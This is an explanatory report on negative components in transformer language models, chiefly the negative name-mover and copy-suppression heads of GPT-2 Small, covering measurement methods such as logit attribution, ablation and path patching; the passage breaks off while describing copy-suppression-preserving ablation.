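# Suppression heads, copy suppression and other negative components in transformer language models

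## What are negative components, and how are they measured?

Negative components are the parts of a language model whose main measured effect is to lower the scores of particular words. They can be attention heads or single neurons, and they occur in transformers, the neural-network design behind GPT-2 and most later language models. Researchers usually look for the components that produce the right answer, but several times they have also found a head that lowers the score of a word the rest of the model is promoting, often the correct word.

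Most of the detailed evidence comes from one model, GPT-2 Small, which OpenAI released in 2019. It is tiny by current standards, with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. Papers identify each head by its layer and its number within that layer, both counted from zero, so 10.7 (L10H7 in some papers) is head 7 of layer 10.

### Tokens, logits and softmax

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary (about 50,000 entries for GPT-2). At every position it gives each token in the vocabulary a score, the logit, for how strongly it expects that token next. The softmax function then converts the scores into probabilities:

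p(token) = exp(logit of the token) / sum of exp(logit) over the whole vocabulary

Suppression is useful because the probabilities share a denominator. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) opens with the example "All's fair in love and". Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the only possible continuations are "love", with a logit of 5, and "war", with a logit of 4. "Love" then has a probability of 73%. If one head lowers the logit of "love" by 2, its probability falls to 27% and the probability of "war" rises to 73%, even though the logit of "war" hasn't changed.

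The probability of the right answer, "war", can rise because its own logit rose or because a rival token's logit fell, and the probability alone doesn't show which happened. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, list this as one of the drawbacks of log-probability as a metric, because the two effects probably involve different mechanisms.

Adding the same amount to every logit also leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. A logit therefore has no meaningful zero, and "lowering" a token means lowering its logit relative to something else, such as a rival token's logit or the average across the vocabulary. For this reason, *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) centres the logits by subtracting their average before comparing them. By this measure, a component that adds 1 to the logit of every token except "love" has suppressed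 "love".

### The residual stream and what writes to it

Each token position has a vector called the residual stream, which is 768 numbers long in GPT-2 Small. It starts as an encoding of the token and its position, and every layer computes something from it and adds the result back in. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own and is just the sum of the initial encoding and everything earlier layers have added. After the last layer, the model rescales the vector and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, which holds one vector per vocabulary token. A token's logit is the dot product of its unembedding vector with the rescaled stream. Since components can only add to the stream, a later component can undo an earlier contribution only by adding its negative.

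Each layer contains a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which is a set of neurons. A neuron computes one number, its activation, from the residual stream at its own position. It then multiplies a fixed output vector by that number and adds the result to the stream. If the output vector points away from the unembedding vectors of certain tokens, the neuron lowers those tokens' logits whenever its activation is positive.

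Attention heads move information between positions. The literature on suppression consistently follows Elhage and colleagues in splitting a head into two parts. The QK circuit (for query and key) compares the current position with itself and every earlier one, and produces attention weights that sum to one. The OV circuit (for output and value) determines what the head adds for each unit of attention. The head's output at position i is the sum over j of A_ij · W_OV · x_j, where x_j is the residual stream at position j, A_ij is the attention weight and W_OV is a fixed matrix. When researchers say that a head "attends", "reads" or "writes", they mean these multiplications.

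The QK circuit determines where a head attends and how strongly, but attention weights are never negative, so the sign of the head's effect on a token comes from the OV circuit. Multiplying W_OV by the embedding matrix on one side and the unembedding matrix on the other gives a table of how attending to any token changes the logit of every token. In a head that copies, the diagonal of this table is mostly positive, so attending to "love" raises the logit of "love". Elhage and colleagues used the table's eigenvalues as a summary and judged that 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model copied to a significant degree. If a head's diagonal is strongly negative, attending to a token generally lowers that token's logit.

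### Reading off a contribution

Because the residual stream is a sum, each logit is very nearly a sum too. Direct logit attribution therefore measures a component's direct effect on a token's logit as the dot product of the component's output with the token's unembedding vector.

Suppose a toy stream has two numbers, and the unembedding vectors are (1, 0.5) for "love" and (−0.4, 0.6) for "war". The head from the softmax example writes (−1.5, −1). Ignoring the rescaling, its direct effect is −1.5 − 0.5 = −2 on "love" and 0.6 − 0.6 = 0 on "war".

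The contributions are not quite additive because the rescaling divides the residual stream by a factor that depends on the whole vector, so each component slightly changes the weight of all the others. McGrath and colleagues hold this factor at its value from the actual run, which makes the contributions strictly additive.

The logit lens applies the same projection to the accumulated residual stream partway through the model, as though the model ended there, to show which tokens score highest. McDougall and colleagues use it in GPT-2 Small to establish which tokens the earlier layers already favour before head 10.7 acts. The method assumes that middle layers encode predictions in roughly the same way as the last one, which does not always hold. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that the lens gives no plausible predictions for models such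 as BLOOM and GPT-Neo, so testing a lens-based GPT-2 finding in other models may require a different tool.

### Taking a component out

Direct logit attribution measures what a component contributes directly to the logits, but not how the model's output would change without that component. To measure that change, researchers ablate the component by replacing its output with another value and running the rest of the model.

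The measured effect of an ablation depends on what replaces the component's output. Zero ablation replaces it with a vector of zeros. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) found that this gave noisy results in GPT-2 Small, perhaps because later parts of the model depend on a component's average output being present. They preferred mean ablation, which uses the average output over a reference set of prompts and so removes only what varies across that set. Their test sentences looked like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the answer is "Mary", and they averaged over sentences with the same template but three unrelated names. After the ablation, a head's output could still indicate that a name comes next, but not which name. Resample ablation uses the component's output on a different prompt. The effect varies considerably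 with the prompt chosen, so McGrath and colleagues used 15 alternative prompts.

Ablation measures a component's total effect, including any changes it causes in later layers. The direct effect holds the later layers fixed. In a 7-billion-parameter model of Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family, McGrath and colleagues found that the total effect was smaller than the direct effect for most layers and prompts. This is unexpected, because ablating a component also affects every later component that uses its output. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, give an example in which a head contributes 0.5 to the right token's logit, but ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2 because changes in later layers make up the other 0.3. With a negative head the signs reverse, so removing a head that adds −2 to the logit of "love" may raise that logit by much less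 than 2.

Wang and colleagues introduced path patching, which separates the routes by which an effect travels. To test whether a head acts on the logits directly, they ran the model on an original sentence and on a copy with different names, and stored all the activations. They then reran the original sentence, taking that head's output from the altered copy and freezing every other attention head at its original output. No other head could pass the change along, so any change at the end of the residual stream came from the head itself. They recomputed the MLPs, so their "direct" effects include routes through MLP layers, which direct logit attribution leaves out. The same procedure can end at a second head's query instead of the logits, in which case it measures how the first head influences where the second head attends.

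Heimersheim and Nanda describe two possibilities that only path patching can distinguish. Component A may affect the output only through component B, or it may affect the output directly while B reads A's contribution and cancels part of it. Ordinary patching of whole components gives the same result in both cases. Path patching separates them because A has a direct route to the output only in the second case, where B acts as a suppressing head would.

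### The choice of metric

For the Mary-and-John sentences, the standard measure is the logit difference, which is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Wang and colleagues report an average of 3.56 for GPT-2 Small over 100,000 sentences. A difference of that size means "Mary" is about 35 times as likely as "John", although "Mary" gets only 49% of the probability on average because other tokens get some too. Adding the same amount to both logits doesn't change the difference, and contributions to it add up across components.

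Probabilities do not add up in this way. The −2 that lowered the probability of "love" by 46 percentage points in the made-up example would lower it by less than 2 points if "love" had started at logit 10. Worse, a probability cannot fall below zero, so a measurement based on probability can miss a negative component completely.

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, show this happening with heads 10.7 and 11.10 of GPT-2 Small, both of which lower the correct name's logit. They altered the sentences so that Mary did the giving and "John" became the right answer, then restored one head's original output at a time and measured the probability of "Mary". A head counted as detected if its effect was more than two standard deviations from the average. But "Mary" had only a 3% probability in the altered sentences, so restoring a head could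 lower it by at most 3 points, and the cut-off was 2.7. Restoring head 11.10 lowered it by 2.2 points, so that head was not detected. Both heads were detected when the effect was measured by logit difference. When Zhang and Nanda instead replaced all the names with unrelated ones, the starting probability of "Mary" was only 0.05%, and neither head was detected using probability.

*Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024) similarly argues that, on multiple-choice questions, a component's demotion of an option is visible in the logits. It can be hard to see in the probabilities, because after softmax a demoted option and an average one can both be near zero.

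Logit difference can also mislead, because it can grow when the right answer's logit rises or when the wrong one's falls. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise checking each answer's logit separately. They imagine a component that always adds −1 to the logit of a repeated name, which is "John" in the example sentence. This component increases the logit difference by 1, so it helps with the task even though its effect on "John" is negative. *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) uses a metric that compares the change in the correct answer's logit with the change in the mean logit over all four options, so a component that works only by lowering wrong options still gets credit.

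### Three mechanisms called inhibition

Researchers in this field use "inhibition" for mechanisms that have little in common, which causes a good deal of confusion.

A component is negative when its output lowers a token's logit. For example, the negative name-mover heads that Wang and colleagues found (10.7 and 11.10) attend to a name and write in the direction opposite to it.

A head can instead steer another head's attention away from a position. Wang and colleagues' S-inhibition heads, where S stands for the subject of the sentence, act on the queries of the name-mover heads, which copy whatever name they attend to. Patching out the S-inhibition heads' signal makes the name movers attend more to the first "John". None of the four S-inhibition heads is among the five heads that stood out for their direct effect on the logit difference. They affect the output by changing what the name movers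 copy, so ablation can reveal their effect where direct logit attribution would show little. Such steering can be prevention or double prevention (stopping something that would itself have prevented an outcome), depending on what the steered head would otherwise have done.

Finally, a component can lower another component's activation. A neuron's activation depends on the dot product of the residual stream with its input weights, so anything that writes along the negative of those weights makes the neuron fire less. There is less evidence for this effect. Elhage and colleagues saw hints of what they called "memory management", in which heads and neurons erase earlier contributions by writing their negatives. They cited neurons whose input and output weights point in nearly opposite directions, and heads that attend mainly to the current token and have large negative eigenvalues in their output-value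 matrix. Such erasure would lower the activation of any later component that depends on the erased information, but these patterns in the weights don't demonstrate that this happens.

A single head can combine these mechanisms. Any output that opposes "love" also enters the residual stream that later layers read, unless only the unembedding follows the head.

### Negative does not mean harmful

McDougall and colleagues define negative heads as attention heads that primarily reduce the model's confidence in particular completions. The definition covers both correct and incorrect completions. For example, a head that reduces confidence in "love" makes the model's prediction worse if the next word is "love" and better if it is "war".

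On the Mary-and-John sentences, head 10.7 lowers the logit of the right name, and patching out its direct contribution increases the logit difference. But on OpenWebText, an open replication of GPT-2's training data, ablating the same head raises the average loss, which is the penalty for giving a low probability to the token that actually comes next. Most of that effect runs through the direct path from the head to the logits, so the benefit comes from the suppression itself. The conflict between the two results is partly a product of the test. The correct answer in the Mary-and-John sentences is always a name already in the text, so a head that lowers the logits of words already in the context will look harmful in every one of them.

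## What do the negative name-mover heads do?

The negative name-mover heads are heads 10.7 and 11.10 of GPT-2 Small. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", they attend to "Mary" and lower its logit, although "Mary" is the right answer. Wang and colleagues found them while working out how the model predicts the correct name.

### The indirect-object task

In the second half of the example, "John" is the subject and "Mary", who receives the drink, is the indirect object. The task is to predict the indirect object. Wang and colleagues generated their sentences from 15 templates, 100 English first names and short lists of places and objects, with the two names in either order. They report that GPT-2 Small gives the right name a higher probability than the wrong one in 99.3% of the sentences, with an average logit difference of 3.56 and an average probability of 49% for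 the right name.

These averages hide some failures. *GPT-2 sometimes fails at IOI* reports that when the model was run on all 9 million sentences that fit one of the two name orders, it could not do the task for some names, including "Lisa".

A model can solve the task by listing the names so far, discarding any name that occurs twice, and outputting the one that is left. Wang and colleagues argue that GPT-2 Small does roughly this, and they used the idea to trick the model. Between the part that introduces the two names and the part about the gift, they inserted a sentence that repeats the right answer, such as "Mary had a good day". The mean logit difference fell to 1.23, and the model gave the wrong name a higher logit than the right one 23% of the time. When the inserted sentence repeated "John" instead, the logit difference rose slightly, to 3.64. The drop therefore came from repeating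 "Mary" rather than from the extra sentence itself.

### The circuit

Wang and colleagues attribute most of this behaviour to 26 attention heads in seven classes.

| Class | Heads | Role in the example sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | 2.2, 4.11 | At "went", record that the word before it was "John" |
| Duplicate-token heads | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | At the second "John", attend to the first "John" |
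| Induction heads | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | At the second "John", attend to "went" |
| S-inhibition heads | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | At "to", attend to the second "John" and steer the name movers away from the first |
| Name-mover heads | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | At "to", attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name-mover heads | 10.7, 11.10 | At "to", attend to "Mary" and lower its logit |
| Backup name-mover heads | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Help to copy names if the name movers are ablated |

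After a pattern A B ... A, an induction head normally attends to B and raises its logit, so it would predict "went" after the second "John". In this circuit, the induction heads' output matters mainly as a sign that "John" has occurred before, and where. These heads can attend to "went" only because the previous-token heads have already marked it as the word that follows "John".

The S-inhibition heads carry the information about the repetition from the second "John" to the last word, "to", where the model makes its prediction. The name movers there attend mostly to "Mary" and copy it, while the negative name movers also attend to "Mary" but lower its logit.

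The circuit still produced 87% of the full model's logit difference when every head outside it was mean-ablated. It did worse on causal scrubbing, a harsher test that swaps in activations from other inputs wherever the proposed explanation implies this shouldn't matter. According to a comment under the study's companion post, *Some lessons learned from studying indirect object*, the scrubbed model kept 50% of the logit difference on average, but this varied widely across sentences. A stricter version, which preserved only the direct connections between heads inside the circuit, kept 22%. The circuit probably captures the main route to the answer, but much of the computation happens outside the connections in the diagram.

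### How heads 10.7 and 11.10 turned up

Wang and colleagues started at the logits and worked backwards. They used path patching to measure each head's direct effect at the last word. They replaced the head's output with its output on a sentence with three unrelated names, such as "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Charlie gave a drink to". No name occurs twice in that sentence, so the replacement carries no useful information about who the indirect object is. If the replacement lowers the logit difference, the head's original output was helping the model choose "Mary" over "John".

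Only a few heads, all in the last layers, had a large effect. Patching head 9.6, 9.9 or 10.0 lowered the logit difference considerably, and these heads were labelled name movers. Patching head 10.7 or 11.10 raised it.

That rise could mean that the two heads lower the logit of "Mary" or that they raise the logit of "John". Wang and colleagues compared how much attention each head paid to a name with how far its output pointed towards that name's unembedding vector. The more attention a name mover paid to a name, the further its output pointed towards that vector (correlation above 0.81 over 500 samples). The negative heads attend to names in the same way, but their output points away from the name, so they lower the logit of "Mary".

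*VISIT* (2023) finds the same pattern in the example sentence using a different method, a tool that projects the output of each part of the model onto the vocabulary. "Mary" is among the most probable tokens in the name movers' projections but has a low probability in the negative heads' projections. The tool also traces the output of the layer-10 negative head to the value vector at the word "Mary", as expected if the head suppresses what it attends to.

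### The negative copy score

All of this evidence comes from the task's own sentences. To check what the heads do with names in general, Wang and colleagues calculated a copy score from the weights. They took the residual stream at a name's position just after the first MLP layer, where it still mostly encodes the name itself, and multiplied it by the head's OV matrix. This gives what the head would write if it attended only to that name. They then applied the final layer norm and the unembedding matrix, and checked whether the name was among the five tokens with the highest logits. The copy score is the proportion of 1,000 samples in which it was. All three name movers score above 95%, while an average head scores below 20%.

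The negative copy score is the same calculation with the sign of the OV matrix flipped. A name in the top five after the flip is, roughly speaking, one of the five tokens the original head would push down most. The negative name movers score 98%, compared with 12% for an average head.

That is strong evidence about what the two heads write when they attend to a name. But the calculation fixes the attention at 100%, so it can't show when or why the heads attend to a name. It also counts only ranks, so a head could reach 98% while barely lowering each name's logit. The path-patching result shows that the effect is large enough to matter.

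*Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (2024) reaches the same classification from the weights, using a different method that scores how well a head implements a given relation between words, such as country to capital. The method classified all three name movers as copying names and both negative heads as suppressing them.

### How S-inhibition heads work

The S-inhibition heads also work against a name, but by changing where other heads attend. Wang and colleagues found them by looking for what controls the name movers. A head's output depends on its queries, keys and values. The name movers' values seemed only to carry the name to be copied. Their keys at "Mary" come from early in the sentence, before anything has been repeated, so they probably hold little information about the task. The team therefore focused on the queries, which the model computes at the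 last word. They patched each earlier head's path into those queries, and the logit difference fell significantly for four heads (7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10).

These four heads put 51% of their attention on the second "John", on average. Wang and colleagues identified two signals in the heads' output. The token signal identifies the repeated name, which makes the name movers avoid "John". The position signal indicates where the name first occurred and makes the name movers avoid that position, whatever name is there.

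The team measured the two signals separately by taking the S-inhibition heads' output on altered sentences and inserting it into a run on the original sentence. Swapping the first two names, for example, gives "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave". The repeated name is still "John", but its first occurrence is now where "Mary" was, so only the position signal is wrong. Keeping the first two names in their original order but making Mary the giver inverts both signals. Replacing the names with unrelated ones in the same layout keeps the position signal correct but makes the token signal uninformative.

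Six combinations are possible, and the results are close to a simple sum:

logit difference ≈ 2.31 · S_pos + 0.99 · S_tok

S_pos is 1 if the position signal is the original and −1 if it is inverted. S_tok is 1 for the original token signal, 0 for unrelated names and −1 for an inverted signal. The table gives the measured logit differences, followed in brackets by the values from the formula.

| Token signal | Original position signal | Inverted position signal |
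|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 (3.30) | −0.99 (−1.32) |
| Unrelated names | 2.45 (2.31) | −1.96 (−2.31) |
| Inverted | 1.77 (1.32) | −3.16 (−3.30) |

The position signal matters more than twice as much as the token signal. With the wrong position and the right token, the model gives "John" a higher logit than "Mary". With both signals inverted, the lead for "John" is almost as large as the normal lead for "Mary", because the name movers now attend to "John" and copy it. The formula's average error is 7% of the normal logit difference. The experiment recomputed everything after the S-inhibition heads, so these numbers include any effect of the signals on the negative heads.

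The position signal comes from further upstream. Patching altered position information into the duplicate-token and induction heads caused at least 88% of the drop in logit difference seen when patching the S-inhibition heads directly. Changing the repeated name but not its position caused less than 8% of that drop. The signal seems to encode the distance between the two occurrences of "John" rather than an absolute position. Patching in output from sentences with a longer opening but the same distance between the two occurrences left the logit difference almost unchanged (3.57 instead of 3.56). Wang and colleagues regard the exact content of both signals as an open question.

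Later researchers have mostly adopted this account. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes the main part of the signal as an instruction not to attend to whichever of the first two names is repeated. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) uses the link from S-inhibition heads to name-mover queries as a known connection to check a new attribution method.

The terminology is less settled. *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* (2025) uses "S-Inhibitor" for heads in layers 14 and 15 of a deeper model that attend to the repeated name and directly lower its logit. Those are negative heads as this report uses the term, and they share little except the name with GPT-2 Small's S-inhibition heads.

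### What steers the negative heads?

If the S-inhibition signal directs the name movers' attention to "Mary", it may also direct the negative heads' attention there, and so help them suppress the right answer. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, found some evidence of this in GPT-2 Small. They split the model's weight matrices into thousands of small components and traced which ones feed which on the Mary-and-John sentence. Three output components of S-inhibition head 8.6 feed the queries of both name mover 9.6 and negative head 11.10. In 11.10, the query components that matter most for attending from "to" to "Mary" respond to prepositions and verbs, and the key components that matter most respond to names. Deleting these components from the weights shifted the head's attention.

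That deletion shows that the components inside 11.10 control its attention, but it doesn't show that the signal from 8.6 does. The three components are the strongest contributors within head 8.6, but other heads may contribute more. McDougall and colleagues conclude that the name movers entirely control the negative heads on this task. Both could be true if most of the S-inhibition heads' influence reaches the negative heads through the name movers. Cao and colleagues didn't test this, and they studied only one sentence.

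Whether a negative head helps or hurts the model's prediction also depends on where it attends. According to *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023), negative head 19.1 in GPT-2 Medium attends to the repeated name and lowers that name's logit, which makes the right answer more likely. Its queries depend on mostly different heads from those that feed into the ordinary name-mover heads.

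### The hedging guess

Wang and colleagues suggested that training may produce heads that lower the right answer's probability because they help the model to "hedge" and so avoid a high loss when it makes a mistake. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, so a confident error produces a very high loss.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the model gives "Mary" 99% and some other word 1%, and a negative head changes this to 90% and 10%. The loss rises from 0.01 to 0.11 when "Mary" comes next, and falls from 4.6 to 2.3 when the other word does. This hedge lowers the average loss if the model's first guess is wrong more than about 4% of the time.

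The arithmetic makes the idea plausible, but Wang and colleagues presented it as speculation and didn't test it. Their main experiments could hardly have supported it. Hedging lowers the loss only when the favoured word is wrong, and they built every sentence so that "Mary" would be right. They also measured the gap between two names, but the benefit of hedging depends on the loss over everything that might come next. Ordinary text could continue "gave a drink to" with "the", "his" or "a", and a model that is too sure of "Mary" would have a higher loss there. McDougall and colleagues later found some support for the idea in measurements of the model's confidence, though they treat it as one of several candidate explanations. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) still lists it as one hypothesis.

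### What one task could not show

The name "negative name mover" describes the heads' behaviour on sentences where the answer is always a name. In those sentences "Mary" is the indirect object, the only name that occurs once, and the word that the name movers are already promoting. A head that responds to any one of these properties would attend to "Mary" every time, so the task can't show which of them the negative heads respond to. The copy score can't show this either, because it doesn't measure attention.

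Wang and colleagues found an early sign that the negative heads' behavior does not depend on names. They also ran the model on sequences of 100 random tokens followed by an exact repeat, where the right prediction is the token that came next the first time. Most of the name movers and backup heads raised that token's logit, and the negative heads lowered it. Because random tokens contain no indirect objects, Wang and colleagues concluded that the heads take part in predicting tokens from context more generally. McDougall and colleagues conclude from similar results that a component can seem to run an algorithm specific to one task when it is doing something more general.

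The choice of task made this mistake easier to make. The companion post calls the approach "streetlight interpretability" because the team picked a behaviour they expected to be able to explain. It adds that the circuit probably differs subtly from template to template. The standard deviation of the logit difference was around 40%, and the team had no good explanation for it. Since they averaged over all the sentences, a negative head that acted strongly on some and hardly at all on others would have seemed to have a steady, moderate effect.

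A head may also have other roles that the task never involves. *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* found many relations besides name copying in the weights of the five mover heads. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) studied all 144 heads of GPT-2 Small in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*. They used sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many directions that are rarely active, and inspected by hand the ten directions most closely tied to each head. They estimate that at least 90% of the heads have several unrelated roles. Head 10.7 may be an exception, since McDougall and colleagues argue that it has one main role across ordinary text, which is not specific to names.

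## How does a copy-suppression head work?

A copy-suppression head lowers the logit of a word that earlier layers predict and that already appears in the text. McDougall and colleagues identified the mechanism by studying head 10.7, one of the two negative name movers in GPT-2 Small, on ordinary web text instead of sentences about Mary and John.

"Copy Suppression: Comprehensively Understanding an Attention Head" claims that copy suppression accounts for at least 76.9% of what the head does across text like GPT-2's training data. The evidence about what the head writes is strong, but the evidence about what makes it attend to a particular word is weaker, a difference the 76.9% figure partly obscures.

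### From "love" to "war"

Given the text "All's fair in love and", components in earlier layers predict "love" as the next word. Words that have appeared once in a text often appear again, so copying one is a reasonable, if crude, guess. By layer 10, the residual stream at "and" therefore points partly towards the unembedding vector of "love".

Head 10.7 then attends from "and" back to the earlier "love". Its query comes from the residual stream at "and", which contains the early prediction. Its key at the earlier position encodes the word there. When the query and key match, the attention score is high.

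Finally, the OV circuit turns what it reads at "love" into a vector that points away from the unembedding vector of "love". Adding this vector to the stream at "and" lowers the logit of "love", so "war" can overtake it.

These steps work the same way whether "love" is the right or wrong answer. On the Mary-and-John sentences, the name movers predict "Mary", which is already in the text, so the same three steps lower the logit of the right name.

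In one of several examples that McDougall and colleagues give from OpenWebText, the text so far is "Millions of Adobe users picked easy-to-guess". The earlier layers favour "Adobe" as the next word, but head 10.7 attends to "Adobe" in the text and lowers its logit. The actual next word is "passwords".

The head's attention weights always sum to one, so when there is nothing to suppress, its attention must go somewhere that has little effect. *Decomposing the QK circuit with bilinear sparse dictionary*, a study of attention in GPT-2 Small, describes the marker at the beginning of a text as such a place. It reports a direction in the query input that makes several heads attend to this marker, which in effect switches them off.

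The copying has to come before the suppression, because a head can respond to a prediction only if the prediction is already in the residual stream when the model computes the head's query. In the small models of *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025), the suppressing heads also lower the logits of tokens they attend to, but they work in parallel with the copying heads. They cannot receive the copying heads' output, so they can't correct it in the way head 10.7 does.

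### How often this happens in web text

McDougall and colleagues focused on head 10.7's direct path to the logits, which provides most of the head's benefit on OpenWebText. Mean-ablating that path raised the average loss, about 3.03, by 0.0102, while mean-ablating the indirect paths raised it by 0.0016.

The benefit is also concentrated in a small part of the text. Half of the head's loss-reducing effect comes from the 5% of completions where it matters most. The team sampled completions from this 5% and counted one as copy suppression if it met three conditions:

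1. Just before head 10.7, one of the model's ten most probable next tokens, as measured by the logit lens, already appeared in the context.
2. The token the head was acting on was one of the two it attended to most.
3. That token was also one of the ten whose logits the head lowered most.

Of the sampled completions, 80% met all three conditions. The third is hard to meet, since ten tokens are only 0.02% of the vocabulary. The first is easier, because a long text will often contain some of the model's top ten guesses. The sample comes only from the 5% of completions where the head is most useful, so the 80% figure doesn't describe the other 95%, which account for half of the head's benefit.

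### What the head writes

To find out what head 10.7 does with any word it attends to, McDougall and colleagues multiplied its weights into one large table:

W_U · W_OV · MLP0(W_E)

W_E is the embedding matrix, MLP0 is the first MLP layer and W_U is the unembedding matrix. As in the table for copying heads, the diagonal entry in the column for "love" is the change in the logit of "love" when the head attends only to "love", ignoring the rescaling before the logits.

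If the head suppresses the tokens it attends to, the diagonal entries should be among the most negative in their columns. For 84.70% of the vocabulary, the diagonal entry is one of the ten most negative out of about 50,000, and for 98.86% it is in the lowest 5%.

The table uses the output of the first MLP layer, which McDougall and colleagues call the effective embedding, because it is a better guide to which token is at a position than the raw embedding. The later layers seem not to need the raw embedding. When McDougall and colleagues deleted it from the stream just after the first MLP layer had added its output, the average loss over 3,000 documents fell slightly, from 3.047 to 3.044.

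The calculation assumes that the head attends to a single token and that this token's position contains only the token's identity. In real text, the head spreads its attention, and by layer 10 each position also contains information from the surrounding words. The team therefore examined pairs of positions in OpenWebText where the head's attention from one to the other was above 10%. In 78.24% of these pairs, the attended token was among the ten tokens the head suppressed most. This is close to the 84.70% calculated from the weights, so the table seems to describe the head's output well on real text.

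Sparse autoencoders give some independent support. *Attention SAEs Scale to GPT-2 Small* reports a family of directions in the model's attention outputs that make it less likely to predict a token from earlier in the context, and links them to copy suppression.

### Which words escape

The tokens that head 10.7 suppresses least are mostly function words such as "of", "that", "their", "the", "to" and "a". Even with a looser cut-off than the top ten, 3,724 tokens, about 7% of the vocabulary, do not count as suppressed. In a random sample of these, McDougall and colleagues found many connecting words and few nouns.

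Function words have shorter unembedding vectors than average in GPT-2 Small, which probably makes large changes in their logits harder to produce. The weaker suppression of function words also fits the head's role of counteracting copying by earlier layers. A text about Adobe is more likely than other texts to mention Adobe again, but the appearance of "the" barely helps predict whether "the" comes next. Copying function words would therefore do little to improve predictions, so earlier layers produce little such copying for the head to suppress.

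### Suppressing related forms

The head's strongest effect is often on a token slightly different from the one it attends to. In 42% of the pairs of positions, the attended token was among the ten most suppressed, but the head suppressed another token more. In 90% of those cases, the other token was a related form of the same word. McDougall and colleagues count two tokens as related if they differ only in capitalisation, a leading space or being singular or plural, if they share a root (as "drive" and "driver" do), or if one is a fragment of the other.

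| Text so far | Attended token | Token the head lowers | Actual next token |
|---|---|---|---|
| "America's private prisons ... the biggest private" | "prisons" | "prison" | a dash |
| "Berkeley to offer course ... university of" | "keley" | "Berkeley" | "California" |
| "Wrap up the salmon fillets in the foil, carefully" | "Wrap" | "wrapping" | "sealing" |

The Berkeley case comes from the way GPT-2 splits text into tokens. "Berkeley" with a space before it is one token, but without the space it becomes "Ber" and "keley". The head attends to the fragment and lowers the logit of the whole-word token.

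The head lowers related forms partly because their unembedding vectors are similar, so pushing against one also pushes against the others. But the similarity is too small to explain the full effect. The average cosine similarity between the attended token and the related token that the head lowered most was 0.52, where 1 means that two vectors point the same way and 0 means that they are perpendicular. At that similarity, if the head wrote the exact negative of the vector for "prisons", and the vectors for "prisons" and "prison" had equal length, the logit of "prison" would fall about half as far as the logit of "prisons", but in these cases the related token's logit fell further.

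McDougall and colleagues suggest "semantic copy suppression" as a better description of the mechanism. "Semantic" is a little too broad, since their rules cover spelling, word forms and token boundaries. They would count "wrap" and "wrapping" as related, but not "wrap" and "cover".

The suppression of related forms may also have developed later than the rest. McDougall and colleagues point out that what a head does in the finished model may not be the reason it formed. A head's role can change a great deal during training. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) traces a suppressing head in Pythia-160M, a small model with public training checkpoints. The head's direct effect on the repeated token went from −0.005 at step 512 to −6.220 at the end of training.

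### Where the head attends

The second large table concerns attention. Before the head converts its attention to weights that sum to one, each pair of positions has an attention score, which depends on the stream at the current position (the query side) and at the earlier position (the key side). McDougall and colleagues calculated the score for every combination of a predicted token and a token in the context:

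W_U · W_QK · MLP0(W_E)

The query side uses a token's unembedding vector, as though the stream at the current position contained only a prediction of that token. The key side uses a token's effective embedding, as in the first table. Each row is a predicted token and each column is a token that might be in the context, so the diagonal holds the scores for a token paired with itself.

For 95.72% of the vocabulary, the diagonal entry is the largest in its row. If the residual stream at "and" contained only a prediction of "love", an earlier "love" would get a higher attention score than almost any other word.

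A simpler explanation needs to be ruled out, which is that the head attends to earlier copies of the current word and doesn't respond to predictions at all. Such a head might produce the same diagonal because GPT-2 Small uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, so the vector for predicting "love" is closely related to the vector for "love" as the current word.

To test whether head 10.7 only matches similar vectors, the team used effective embeddings as both the query and key inputs, so that the query represented the current token instead of a predicted one. If the head only matched similar vectors, the diagonal should have stayed at least as strong, but it became much weaker. With the head's bias terms included, the median rank of the diagonal entry in its row was 1 for predicted tokens and about 78 for current ones.

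Head 3.0, which attends to earlier copies of the current word, shows the opposite pattern. Its median rank was 2 when the query represented the current word and more than 1,900 when it represented a prediction. The name movers show neither pattern, and their best median rank was 561. The weights therefore distinguish heads that attend to earlier copies of the current word from heads that attend to earlier copies of the predicted word, and head 10.7 clearly attends to copies of the predicted word.

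This shows that a prediction is a good enough query to make the head attend to the right word, but not that the real query consists mainly of the prediction. The stream at "and" also contains the current word, its position and whatever earlier layers computed from the rest of the sentence, and any of these could affect the head's attention.

### Deleting everything except copy suppression

To estimate how much of the head's behaviour copy suppression explains, McDougall and colleagues deleted everything the head writes except the part that fits this mechanism. They call this copy-suppression-preserving ablation (CSPA). If the model's predictions hardly change, the deleted part didn't matter much.

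The head's output is a weighted sum of vectors, one for each position it attends to, and CSPA changes this sum in two ways.

The QK part determines which vectors to keep. The logit lens gives each context token's probability of being the next token, as predicted just before head 10.7 acts. CSPA keeps the vectors from the 5% of context tokens with the highest probabilities and replaces the rest with their averages. In a text of 200 tokens, it keeps about ten vectors. At "and", it would keep the vector from "love", because the earlier layers strongly predict "love".

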